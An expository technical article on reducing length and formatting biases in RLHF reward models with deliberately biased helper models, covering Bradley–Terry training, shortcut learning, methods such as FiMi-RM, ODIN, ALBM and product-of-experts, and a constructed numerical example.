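# Using deliberately biased models to debias reward models when bias labels are missing

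## Preference pairs, shortcuts and the missing labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response a numerical score meant to predict human preference. It is trained on people's comparisons of a limited number of answers, and developers can then use it instead of human judges to score as many new answers as training requires. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these scores to train a language model, called the policy. Faults in the reward model carry over to the policy because the policy learns to produce whatever scores well.

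Reward models often score responses on surface features such as length, bullet points, bold type or an agreeable tone. Such a feature is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is not what people value. Some methods train a second, deliberately biased model and use it to find the shortcut in the data or account for it during training, so that the main reward model (the one kept for use) has to learn something else. These methods are attractive because nobody has to annotate which examples reward the shortcut.

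### Learning from pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds two responses to one prompt, and an annotator has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, set out the usual way to learn from them, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns two scores into a probability:

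P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score. Training minimises the average over all pairs of the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two responses score the same, the loss is 0.693. It falls to 0.127 when the chosen response leads by two points and rises to 2.127 when it trails by two. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. It also has no term for the annotator's reason, so a pair in which the better answer is also longer pushes up the scores of both better answers and longer answers.

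### Why a shortcut gets learned

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) described the general problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, before it became a topic for reward models. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, and the network learned position instead of shape. It did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing when the layout changed. They concluded that this kind of training picks any feature that is enough to separate the classes in the training data. A test set drawn at random from the same data cannot reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too. They also warned that larger datasets do not eliminate shortcuts.

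Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proved in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that that warning holds for preference data in a simplified setting. They studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and assumed that the policy's scores are weighted sums of features. DPO then reduces to logistic regression on the feature differences between the chosen and rejected responses, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with a linear reward. The learned weights start at zero, and the first gradient step moves each weight in proportion to the average difference of its feature between chosen and rejected responses. If chosen responses are longer on average, length gets a positive weight in that first step.

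Moya and colleagues show that, except in special cases, later training does not undo this. The surface feature keeps a nonzero weight at the optimum for the whole distribution, which they compute with a linear approximation that holds while score gaps are small. More pairs from the same source therefore do not fix the problem. They also find that a surface feature that is no more common among chosen responses can still gain weight if it correlates with the features that reflect quality. For neural networks and large language models, they show the same pattern in experiments but do not prove it.

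### What a bias label would say

A bias label records whether a shortcut favours the chosen response in a given pair. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) computes it by scoring each response 1 if it has the suspected attribute and 0 if it does not, then subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. The pair is aligned at +1, where the shortcut favours the chosen response, and conflicting at −1, where it favours the rejected one. At 0 the two responses do not differ on the attribute, so the pair carries no information about it. Even length requires a threshold, and *BA-DPO* counts a response as long when it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response in the pair.

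Such labels reveal errors that an average hides. RM-Bench, a public benchmark for reward models, has them by construction, as Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) describe in *Patterning in Practice*. A language model rewrites each response into plainer styles to give a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version. The benchmark then pairs every style of the correct response with every style of the incorrect one. The correct response has the richer style in the Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the incorrect response has the richer style in the Hard split. Their ordinary reward model, trained from Google's Gemma 2 9B, ranked 87.6% of Easy pairs correctly, 70.6% of Normal pairs and 42.4% of Hard pairs. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report similar results with a different base model and different training data. Their Qwen3-4B reward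 model scored 91.3% on Easy and 41.3% on Hard. Both models therefore did worse than chance on Hard pairs, where style and correctness conflict, and Liu and colleagues' larger model, Qwen3-8B, scored about chance, at 49.8%.

The usual summary of such a breakdown is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group of examples. Some training methods try to raise it directly by giving more weight to whichever group the model currently performs worst on. Ye and colleagues point out that these methods need annotations of the surface features, and that such annotations are "often hard to acquire" for preference data.

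Bias labels are easy to produce for the simplest features, because a short script can compute them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several biases by counting: characters for length, line breaks for paragraphs, double asterisks for bold type, and exclamation marks for forced cheer. Flattery and vagueness are harder to label because a person or a model has to judge the response. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate sycophancy from 0 to 10, but those ratings are only as reliable as GPT-4o's judgment. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges picked the more sycophantic of two answers roughly 75 to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Picking the better answer is a different task from rating flattery, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about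 such ratings. Neither counting nor rating can label a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

A bias label also records which way a pair leans, such as towards the longer response, but not whether that lean is harmful. Liu and colleagues note that a longer chosen response does no harm by itself if the model would still rank the pair the same way with the extra length neutralised. Ferrara and colleagues prove a stronger limit. If all annotators lean towards long answers by the same amount, that amount can be moved from the annotators' bias into the reward for length without changing the predicted probability of any judgment. Preference data alone therefore cannot settle whether people value length or are merely swayed by it, so somebody has to decide that, whichever method is used afterwards.

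### The bias-only model

A bias-only model is a helper model restricted so that it learns the suspected shortcut and as little else as possible. One way to restrict it is to limit its input to a character count or a few formatting counts, without the text itself. Another is to let it read everything but make it too small, or train it too briefly, to learn more than the easiest patterns. In both cases it trains on the ordinary preference labels, and its predictions replace the missing bias labels.

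The bias-only model has three main uses. Grouping treats the pairs it ranks correctly as aligned and the pairs it gets wrong as conflicting, then trains the main reward model to do well on both. Product-of-experts training adds the two models' scores before computing the loss, so that the main reward model gains little from learning what the bias-only model already supplies, and drops the bias-only model afterwards. Example weighting keeps the ordinary loss but gives more weight to pairs the bias-only model gets wrong, or less weight to pairs whose label the shortcut alone explains.

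The helper must therefore predict the label from the shortcut without using the content cue, the part of the input that reflects the real quality of a response. If its accuracy is only 50%, it sorts the pairs at random, and its groups and weights are meaningless. If it can detect quality, it will get many pairs right because the chosen response really was better, and the procedure will discount those pairs along with the ones that length explains. The harm is more direct in joint training, because the helper supplies the content signal itself, so the main reward model gets little training pressure to learn it.

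The demands conflict when the helper reads the full text, because more capacity improves its predictions but also lets it pick up more of the content. Even a helper that receives only a character count may pick up a little information about quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour more detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and that some users ask for length outright. Blindness to content is therefore best treated as a matter of degree. *One Bias After Another* (2026) accordingly allows the reward to vary with length in general, but aims to stop verbosity alone from making a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

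### A constructed example

A small constructed example makes these ideas concrete, and later sections return to it. The numbers are invented. There are 1,000 preference pairs, and in each pair the two responses differ on three cues:

- the chosen response has the better content in 65% of pairs;
- the chosen response is longer in 70%;
- the chosen response has more formatting in 75%.

The cues are independent given the label, so once we know which response the annotator chose, knowing that it is longer gives no further information about its content or formatting. This makes the setting easier than real data, where longer answers also tend to have more formatting and more substance.

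Score each cue +1 if it points to the chosen response and −1 if it points to the rejected one. Because of the independence, the weights that minimise the expected Bradley–Terry loss are the log-odds of the three rates: log(0.65/0.35) = 0.619 for content, log(0.70/0.30) = 0.847 for length and log(0.75/0.25) = 1.099 for formatting. The ideal reward gap is

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = 0.619 × content + 0.847 × length + 1.099 × formatting

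Content, the real cue, gets the smallest weight, and that weight also grows most slowly at first. In the analysis by Moya and colleagues, the average differences that drive the first gradient step are 0.30 for content, 0.40 for length and 0.50 for formatting.

Any two of these weights together exceed the remaining one (the tightest case is 0.619 + 0.847 = 1.466 against 1.099). So the model ranks each pair by majority vote among the cues. It is right when at least two of them point to the chosen response:

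- all three: 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 34.1% of pairs
- content and length only: 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.25 = 11.4%
- content and formatting only: 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.75 = 14.6%
- length and formatting only: 0.35 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 18.4%

Before rounding, these shares add up to 78.5%. The last line is the most worrying because in 18.4% of pairs, the model agrees with the annotator even though the rejected response had the better content.

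Bias labels for the two shortcuts would split the data into four groups. The table compares the three-cue model with one that uses content alone.

| Group | Pairs | Three-cue model | Content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting both aligned | 525 | 100% | 65% |
| Length aligned, formatting conflicting | 175 | 65% | 65% |
| Length conflicting, formatting aligned | 225 | 65% | 65% |
| Length and formatting both conflicting | 75 | 0% | 65% |
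| All pairs | 1,000 | 78.5% | 65% |

When the two shortcuts agree, they outweigh content in the three-cue model, whether they favor the right response or the wrong one. Content decides only when they disagree. The model gets all 75 pairs wrong where both shortcuts favor the rejected response, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Even when the chosen response in these pairs has the better content, the model gives it a probability of only 21%. The content-only model has a worst-group accuracy of 65%.

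Ordinary training favors the three-cue model over the content-only model because its expected loss is lower, at 0.470 compared with 0.647. The content-only model's loss is not far below the 0.693 of a model that always assigns each response a 50% probability. Testing on held-out data from the same source would also favor the wrong model, since the three-cue model would score 13.5 percentage points higher than the content-only model. Even a model that used only formatting would score 75%, which is also higher than the content-only model.

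The 70% rate for length is on the high side, since the longer response wins 56 to 63% of the time in the open datasets that Wang and colleagues cite. The rate for formatting is closer to real data. In MultiPref, a public corpus with real annotators, Ferrara and colleagues found that responses with Markdown win at log-odds of 0.98, or about 73% of the time. The 65% rate for content is harder to check, but Wang and colleagues' model reached 70.6% on style-matched pairs, which suggests that 65% is not absurdly low. Real reward models do not fall to zero on conflicting pairs, as the RM-Bench scores above show. Real differences in quality vary in size, and a large one can outweigh both shortcuts.

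The example also helps explain why trained models favour surface features more often than the annotators who labelled their training data did. When the other cues cancel out, the three-cue model correctly gives the response with more formatting a 75% chance, but it ranks that response first every time. In a sample of a widely used training set, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two responses used list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. On test pairs built to differ mainly in structure, models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time. Turning probabilities into rankings accounts for some of that increase. People also mostly favoured the structured version in those test pairs, so part of this "shortcut" may be a real preference.

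Now suppose that a developer suspects length bias but has never thought about formatting. A bias-only model that sees only length meets both demands well. It ranks 700 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, and in this constructed world its input reveals nothing about content beyond what the label already does. The 300 pairs it gets wrong are the length-conflicting ones, and in 225 of them the chosen response has more formatting, so the main reward model could learn formatting from these pairs as well as quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that when a reward model relies on several surface features, a fix aimed at one bias can redirect the pressure to another. Here, using the bias-only model to account for length could leave the main reward model relying on formatting instead of content.

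## A model that sees only length

Length is the easiest shortcut to isolate, because a helper can receive a response's token count (a token is a word or part of a word) and nothing else. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much that one number can do. They removed the learned reward model from reinforcement learning and put a length formula in its place:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

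With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of exactly 156 tokens earns a reward of 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5. The reward therefore peaks at the target length. Policies were trained with this reward on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to open questions, judged by people), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). Language-model judges then compared each trained policy with its starting model. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. The length-only policy won 64% on RLCD, against 63% for the ordinary one, and 59% on Stack, against 58%.

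A control experiment counts against the explanation that the judges simply liked longer answers. Singhal and colleagues also drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, whereas the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so training on length changed more than the length of the answers. They suspect the improvement comes from the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which discourages repetitive padding and pushes the policy towards more descriptive text. When they switched that penalty off, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

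Length is a weak predictor of individual judgments. Always picking the longer response matches the preference label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, while ordinary reward models reached 61.5%, 70% and 80%. Yet the scores of those reward models followed length closely. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. But a reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3, which they attributed to short answers, such as refusals, often being harmless.

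A length-only helper whose only input is which response is longer could lower the Bradley–Terry loss on the WebGPT labels from 0.693 to 0.687 at best. An ordinary reward model's scores contain a much clearer length signal than the labels do, so they are an easier target for training the helper.

### Fitting the length curve

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Kangwen Zhao and colleagues use the scores this way. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages.

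Zhao and colleagues first train a reward model in the usual way as a warm-up, and it picks up the length bias. They leave the bias in place on purpose so that the helper model, which takes only length as input, can fit it.

In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and a small network learns to predict its scores from length. The network turns the token count into 32 numbers (sines and cosines of different frequencies, the device that language models use to encode a word's position) and passes them through two small blocks of layers to a single output. It has about 6,400 parameters, against seven billion in the smaller of the two reward models. It receives no text and no preference labels. Its loss is

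fitting loss = −|ρ(r, f(length))|

where r is the reward model's score, f is the small network and ρ is the Pearson correlation over a batch of responses. Correlation ignores scale and offset, and the absolute value ignores sign as well. So the fitted curve has a meaningful shape, but its height in reward points means nothing.

The third stage trains the reward model again with a second term in its loss:

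debiasing loss = Bradley–Terry loss + |ρ(r, f(length))|

The same correlation appears in both losses with opposite signs, so training the small network raises it and training the reward model lowers it. The two train in alternating turns of eight steps, and the output of one is held constant while the other trains.

This works because, of all functions of length, the average reward at each length correlates best with the reward. If the reward model has zero correlation with that function, its average score is the same at every length. The turns matter because, once the reward model changes, it may lose its correlation with the old averages but still depend on length in a different way, so the small network has to learn the new averages. In the ablation by Zhao and colleagues, freezing the small network in the third stage lowered the length-controlled win rate (explained below) from 72.59%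 to 71.16%.

The correlation between reward and length pools responses to different prompts, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss constrains only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. In principle, a reward model could lower the correlation by giving less reward to every response to prompts that attract long answers, while still preferring the longer response in each pair. A flat plot of reward against length is therefore weaker evidence of debiasing than accuracy on the pairs.

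The fitted curve for the Qwen2.5-7B reward model rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then becomes much flatter and in places slopes slightly downwards. The 100-token figure comes from one model trained on one set of fairly short dialogues, so it may not hold for other models or datasets.

### Accuracy on the two kinds of pair

Zhao and colleagues split their test pairs into aligned ones, where the chosen response is longer, and conflicting ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on aligned pairs fell from 80.72% to 73.60%, and accuracy on conflicting pairs rose from 56.88% to 65.70%. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.14% to 69.75%, because aligned pairs make up 58% of the test set and the losses on them outweighed the gains on conflicting pairs.

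The change was larger for Gemma 2 9B. Its ordinary reward model scored 80.86% on aligned pairs and 47.63% on conflicting ones, which is worse than guessing. After debiasing, it scored 69.07% and 66.38%, and its overall accuracy rose from 66.42% to 67.34%. Worst-group accuracy, the lower of the two group scores, rose by almost nine points for Qwen and almost nineteen for Gemma.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the drop on aligned pairs is not a loss of ability, since a model that ranked by length alone would score 100% there. That explains some of the drop, but perhaps not all of it, because some of the longer answers presumably won by containing more. Accuracy figures don't distinguish those pairs from the ones where length alone swayed the annotator. The reward model in FiMi-RM also gets less training than the ordinary model. Both methods run for 938 steps, but in FiMi-RM 240 steps in the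 second stage and half of the 218 steps in the third go to the small network. The reward model therefore gets about 589 updates, or 63% as many as the ordinary model, which might account for part of the small overall loss on Qwen.

A more useful test is to have the reward model pick or label answers for a policy. Zhao and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares two models' answers. They reported its length-controlled win rate, which statistically corrects for GPT-4's own preference for longer answers. When the Qwen reward model chose the best of eight answers, the win rate against the starting model's answers was 68.25% with the ordinary reward model and 72.59% with FiMi-RM. For Gemma, it rose from 62.91% to 66.68%. When the reward models instead relabelled pairs for Direct Preference Optimization, FiMi-RM raised the win rate from 58.56% to 62.17% for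 Qwen and from 57.35% to 59.47% for Gemma. Qwen's average answer also shrank from 254 tokens to 174.

### Straight lines and local averages

FiMi-RM's main claim against earlier methods is that they treat length bias as a straight line. The plainest of them is the length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per token or character:

corrected reward = r − α × length

Choosing α is difficult. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) applied the same penalty, one point per 1,000 characters, to 33 public reward models. The penalty left the correlation between score and length unchanged at 0.31 for Eurus-RM-7B, whose scores spread over hundreds of points. For Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, it moved the correlation from −0.04 to −0.30, giving a model with almost no length bias a clear bias toward short answers. Applying a penalty while the policy trains can also stop the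 reward from rising at all, as it did on two of the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, let training find the size of the correction. Their reward model has two outputs, or heads, on top of the same language model, one for quality and one for length. The ranking loss uses the sum of the two, so the length head can take over whatever length explains, much as in product-of-experts training. A second loss does the sorting:

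length loss = |ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

When the loss reaches its minimum of −1, the quality head has no correlation with length and the length head correlates perfectly with it. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head. The length head uses the full prompt and response, unlike FiMi-RM's small network, and only the loss confines it to length. When *ODIN* compared policies at equal answer length, its method gave higher judged scores than a length penalty, although the penalty also helped.

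A length score that correlates perfectly with token count is a linear function of token count. The quality score must have no linear trend with length, but it can still depend on length nonlinearly. Suppose answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens are equally common and have average quality scores of 0, 1 and 0. The correlation with length is zero, yet a policy could gain a point by aiming for 100 tokens.

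Zhao and colleagues compare the methods. The first four numeric columns give accuracy split by which response is longer, and the last two give the length-controlled win rate for the best of eight answers.

| Reward model | Qwen, chosen longer | Qwen, rejected longer | Gemma, chosen longer | Gemma, rejected longer | Qwen win rate | Gemma win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.72% | 56.88% | 80.86% | 47.63% | 68.25% | 62.91% |
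| Length penalty | 79.76% | 59.01% | 79.41% | 51.81% | 69.22% | 62.69% |
| *ODIN* | 78.61% | 59.50% | 76.81% | 56.69% | 71.38% | 63.46% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.60% | 65.70% | 69.07% | 66.38% | 72.59% | 66.68% |

FiMi-RM comes closest to equal accuracy on the two kinds of pair and has the best win rates, but it is much less clear that the curve is the reason. In a further test on Qwen, Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line and kept everything else, and the win rate only fell by 0.92 points, to 71.67%. With 805 prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points on each figure, though the comparison is somewhat more precise because both used the same prompts. A polynomial curve gave 67.11%, worse than no debiasing. Most of FiMi-RM's advantage over the older methods therefore seems to come from its training procedure rather than from the shape of the helper.

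Huang and colleagues showed that a curve does not require a neural network, or any training. They assume that a reward is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias at, say, 200 tokens, their method takes already scored responses of similar length, gives the nearest ones the most weight, and fits a short straight line through their scores. Repeating this at every length produces a smooth curve, which they subtract:

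corrected gap = r(A) − r(B) − γ × (f(length of A) − f(length of B))

Setting the constant γ to 1 gives full removal. The function f estimates the average reward at each length, as does FiMi-RM's small network. FiMi-RM uses this estimate to change the reward model so that the curve flattens, while Huang and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. Correcting 300,000 scores took them 30 seconds on one processor. They also found curved relations between length and reward in the ten public reward models they plotted, which supports FiMi-RM's finding that the relation is curved.

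Across the 33 reward models, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation with length from 0.293 to 0.023, whereas the length penalty reduced it only to 0.209. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs, rose by an average of 2.93 points with the correction and 2.18 with the penalty. The corrected scores also helped when Huang and colleagues used them to build training pairs for a policy. With Llama 3 8B and one popular reward model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 41.82% to 51.37% with the correction and to 49.98% with the penalty. A linear penalty can achieve much of the correction's gain if its slope happens to suit the reward model, and across their four combinations of policy and reward model it achieved between 42% and 85%.

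### When length is legitimate

All of these methods aim at a reward that does not depend on length. They assume that responses of any two lengths have the same true quality on average, an assumption Huang and colleagues state most explicitly. If that is false, the average reward at a given length is the sum of the length bias and the average quality of responses of that length, and a model given only length cannot separate the two.

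Suppose, as an invented example, that every 100 tokens normally bring one point of useful detail, and that the reward model adds another half point for the length itself. The fitted curve then rises by 1.5 points per 100 tokens. After subtracting it, a 300-token answer with three points of useful detail and a 100-token answer with one point both score zero, while a padded 300-token answer with one point scores −2. The correction penalizes padding, as intended, but it also erases the advantage of a long answer that contains more useful detail, because the corrected score measures only how good an answer is for its length.

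On RewardBench, the shorter response is correct in 60% of pairs, and always picking the shorter response scores 90% in the benchmark's hardest chat category. Huang and colleagues got their best average gain on RewardBench with γ at 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole fitted curve and leaves a preference for short answers. Some of the gain from removing length bias on RewardBench therefore reflects the benchmark's make-up. Zero correlation between reward and length doesn't suit RewardBench, and it doesn't suit WebGPT either, because longer answers win more often there.

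Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured how much removing length hurts performance on WebGPT in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. Besides ODIN, they tested length balancing, which drops pairs until, at every size of length difference, the chosen response is the longer one as often as the shorter one. Their own method, ALBM, is listed last in the table. The middle columns restate their failure rates as accuracy.

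| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Chosen longer | Rejected longer | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.23% | 80.55% | 35.84% | 0.51 |
| Length balancing | 59.06% | 55.69% | 62.79% | −0.11 |
| *ODIN* | 57.92% | 54.92% | 60.95% | −0.07 |
| ALBM | 63.18% | 69.51% | 53.45% | −0.02 |

Balancing and ODIN both overcorrected. They did worse on pairs where the better answer was longer than on pairs where it was shorter, and overall accuracy dropped by three to four points. Bu and colleagues say that these methods fail on "length-sensitive" data, where length plays a legitimate part, and *Reward Bias Substitution* repeats this as a finding about length-sensitive prompts. But Bu and colleagues counted a pair as length-sensitive whenever the longer response won, without reading the prompt to decide whether it called for a long answer. The FiMi-RM tests split pairs the same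 way. A model with a crude length bias will do well on such pairs by construction, so the rise in failures on them does not show that people needed the longer answers.

The fall in overall accuracy is harder to dismiss, but its size depends on the dataset. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, ODIN lost only 0.06 points on Qwen and gained 1.39 on Gemma. Removing length probably lowers accuracy most when the reward model has learned little else, as seems to happen on WebGPT. The ordinary model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT beat the "pick the longer one" rule by only six points, and when they balanced the data by length, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On Stack, the ordinary model beat the rule by ten points, and the balanced model still reached 61.9%.

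A separate test by Bu and colleagues gives better evidence that the right length depends on the question. Using SHP, a preference dataset built from Reddit posts, they calculated how strongly people's ratings correlate with length in four categories: academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The correlation differed between categories, but the ordinary reward model relied heavily on length in all four, and ODIN relied on it little in all four. The test covers only four categories, and its correlations don't separate useful detail from a mere taste for length, but the results are evidence against using one length correction for every prompt.

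*One Bias After Another* offers a cleaner way to tell overcorrection from a proper correction, because it varies length while keeping the answer correct. It takes school-level maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset and has a language model write wrong answers, short correct answers and wordy versions of the correct answers that average 477 words. It measures how often a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, did better when the correct answer was wordy. Some of the strongest recent models did worse, which the paper interprets as the opposite fault, a penalty on verbosity. The extra words in this test add nothing that the answer needs, which is rarely true of answers to open questions.

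### Letting the prompt decide

ALBM, the remedy that Bu and colleagues propose, keeps the length score and varies its weight. It starts from ODIN's two heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt:

reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

The weight can be large for a request to explain a difficult idea to a child and near zero for a question with a one-line answer. Extra loss terms keep the quality head uncorrelated with length, so length affects the reward mainly through the weighted term. On SHP, ALBM's reliance on length followed people's preferences across the four categories more closely than ODIN's or the ordinary model's.

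In the WebGPT table, ALBM had the highest overall accuracy of the four reward models, and its reward had almost no overall correlation with length. It was also more accurate than the ordinary reward model on a set of dialogues outside its training data (65.13% against 63.40%). But it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model on Stack, and less accurate on WebGPT when Bu and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model with Llama 3 8B or a larger Vicuna. ALBM was more accurate than ODIN in all of these tests.

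Bu and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4o compare them with the policy from the ordinary reward model. ALBM's policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with the rest tied, while ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%. ODIN's policy lost more often than it won on the data they classed as length-sensitive (26% wins, 40% losses), but won more often than it lost on the rest (30% wins, 22% losses). ALBM's policy won more often than it lost on both. However, they describe no correction for GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers, and ALBM's answers were longer than ODIN's on average, so GPT-4o may have favoured them for their length. The length-controlled win rates in the FiMi-RM study are less vulnerable to this bias.

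ALBM learns the prompt-dependent weight from the same preference pairs as everything else, so the weight reflects where annotators choose longer answers, not where longer answers are better. If annotators are easily impressed by length in legal questions, the weight for legal questions will be high. The limit that Ferrara and colleagues proved for preference data applies within a topic as well as to the whole dataset, so the right weight has to come from outside the preference labels.

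ALBM removes one needless restriction. A helper that receives only a token count must treat a 300-token response the same way whether the prompt asks for a recipe or a yes-or-no answer. To treat the two cases differently, some part of the system has to take the prompt as input.

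## A small language model as the length expert

A small language model can read both the prompt and the response, so it can treat length differently for different prompts, but it can also learn anything else in the text that predicts the label. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used such a model as a length helper and combined it with the main reward model by product-of-experts training. How well this works depends on which cues each model learns, and much of that follows from the fact that their scores are added.

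### Origins in language inference

Product-of-experts debiasing comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the training sentences often made a contradiction by inserting a word like "not", so a classifier can do well by spotting negations without comparing the sentences. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) trained a classifier on the hypothesis alone. It labelled 61.8% of a standard test set correctly, compared with 34.2% for always guessing the most common label.

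Three groups proposed similar methods in 2019. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model on hand-picked features, such as how many words the two sentences share. They freeze this model, add its log-probabilities to the main model's, and compute the loss on the sum. Only the main model is updated, and it is used alone at test time. He, Zha and Wang (2019) use the same procedure and describe it as fitting the residual, meaning what the biased model leaves unexplained. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train both models together, but the bias-only model has its own loss and the combined loss updates only the main model.

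Clark and colleagues' method raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 62.40% to 67.92% on HANS, a test set where shared words are misleading half the time, but lowered it by 1.27 points on ordinary test data. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gained 9.8 points on a fact-checking test set balanced so that the verdict can't be predicted from the claim alone.

All three groups knew which bias they wanted to remove and built the helper around it. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) removed the need to know the bias in advance. Their helper reads the whole input but has only 4 million parameters, compared with the main model's 110 million, and they rely on its small size to limit it to easy patterns. The main model's accuracy rose from 26.74% to 56.41% on the HANS examples where shared words mislead, but fell from 98.12% to 81.13% on those where shared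 words help. Shen and colleagues also use a general-purpose helper of this kind.

### Adding the score gaps

For a preference pair, let m be the main reward model's gap, r(chosen) − r(rejected), and let b be the same gap for the helper. Product-of-experts training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to their sum:

loss = −log σ(m + b)

The name comes from how the probabilities combine. In a Bradley–Terry model with gap m, the odds in favor of the chosen response are e^m to 1, so adding two models' gaps multiplies their odds. If the helper gives odds of 7 to 3 and the main model gives 2 to 1, the combined odds are 14 to 3.

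The derivative with respect to m shows how strongly a pair pushes the main model to widen its gap:

d(loss)/dm = −(1 − σ(m + b))

The size of the push equals the probability that the combined model assigns to the rejected response. The table shows this probability for three helpers, both when the main model scores the two responses equally and when it favours the chosen one by two points.

| Helper's gap b | Helper's probability for the chosen response | Push at m = 0 | Push at m = 2 |
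|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.953 | 0.731 |

When b is 0, training is the same as without a helper. The main model learns almost nothing from a pair when the helper is confident and right. If the helper is confident but wrong, the pair still affects training strongly even after the main model ranks it correctly, because the main model has to outweigh the helper's mistake.

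Clark and colleagues point out that the pairs the helper solves might also have taught the main model something about content, so discounting them shrinks the useful training data. Sanh and colleagues showed the extreme case by planting an artificial cue that gave away the label. As the cue approached perfect reliability, their debiased model also got worse, because too few counterexamples remained. Length in preference data is a far less reliable cue than the one they planted.

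Clark and colleagues also give a condition under which adding the scores is exactly right. If the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives

P(label | whole input) ∝ P(label | rest) × P(label | shortcut) / P(label)

Dividing by P(label) makes no difference for preference pairs, since either response is equally likely to come first. Taking log-odds turns the product into m + b, where b is the evidence from the shortcut and m is the evidence from everything else. When the helper is correct, the main model therefore fits best if it ignores the shortcut.

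### The running example with a frozen helper

The constructed example meets the independence condition. It has 1,000 pairs, and content points to the chosen response in 65% of them, length in 70% and formatting in 75%. A helper that sees only which response is longer learns a weight of 0.847, which corresponds to a 70% probability for the longer one. The best combined gap is still

0.619 × content + 0.847 × length + 1.099 × formatting

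The frozen helper already supplies the length term, so the best main model has a length weight of 0 and keeps weights of 0.619 for content and 1.099 for formatting. The length weight is exactly 0 only if the helper's confidence matches its accuracy.

In the first training step, the pushes on the length weight cancel, so it stays at zero. Each of the 700 pairs with a longer chosen response pushes the weight up with a strength of 0.3, and each of the other 300 pushes it down with a strength of 0.7, for a total of 210 in each direction. The formatting weight gets an average push of 0.21, compared with 0.25 in ordinary training. It starts growing a little more slowly but ends at the same value.

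The main model no longer depends on length, but it ranks pairs worse than before. Because formatting outweighs content and length no longer affects the score, the model now ranks every pair by formatting alone. It gets all 250 pairs wrong where formatting favours the rejected response. The ordinary three-cue model got every pair wrong only in the group of 75 where both length and formatting favour the rejected response.

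Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues handle several known biases by summing the scores of multiple helpers. In this example, adding a second frozen helper for formatting would also remove the weight on formatting and leave the weight on content.

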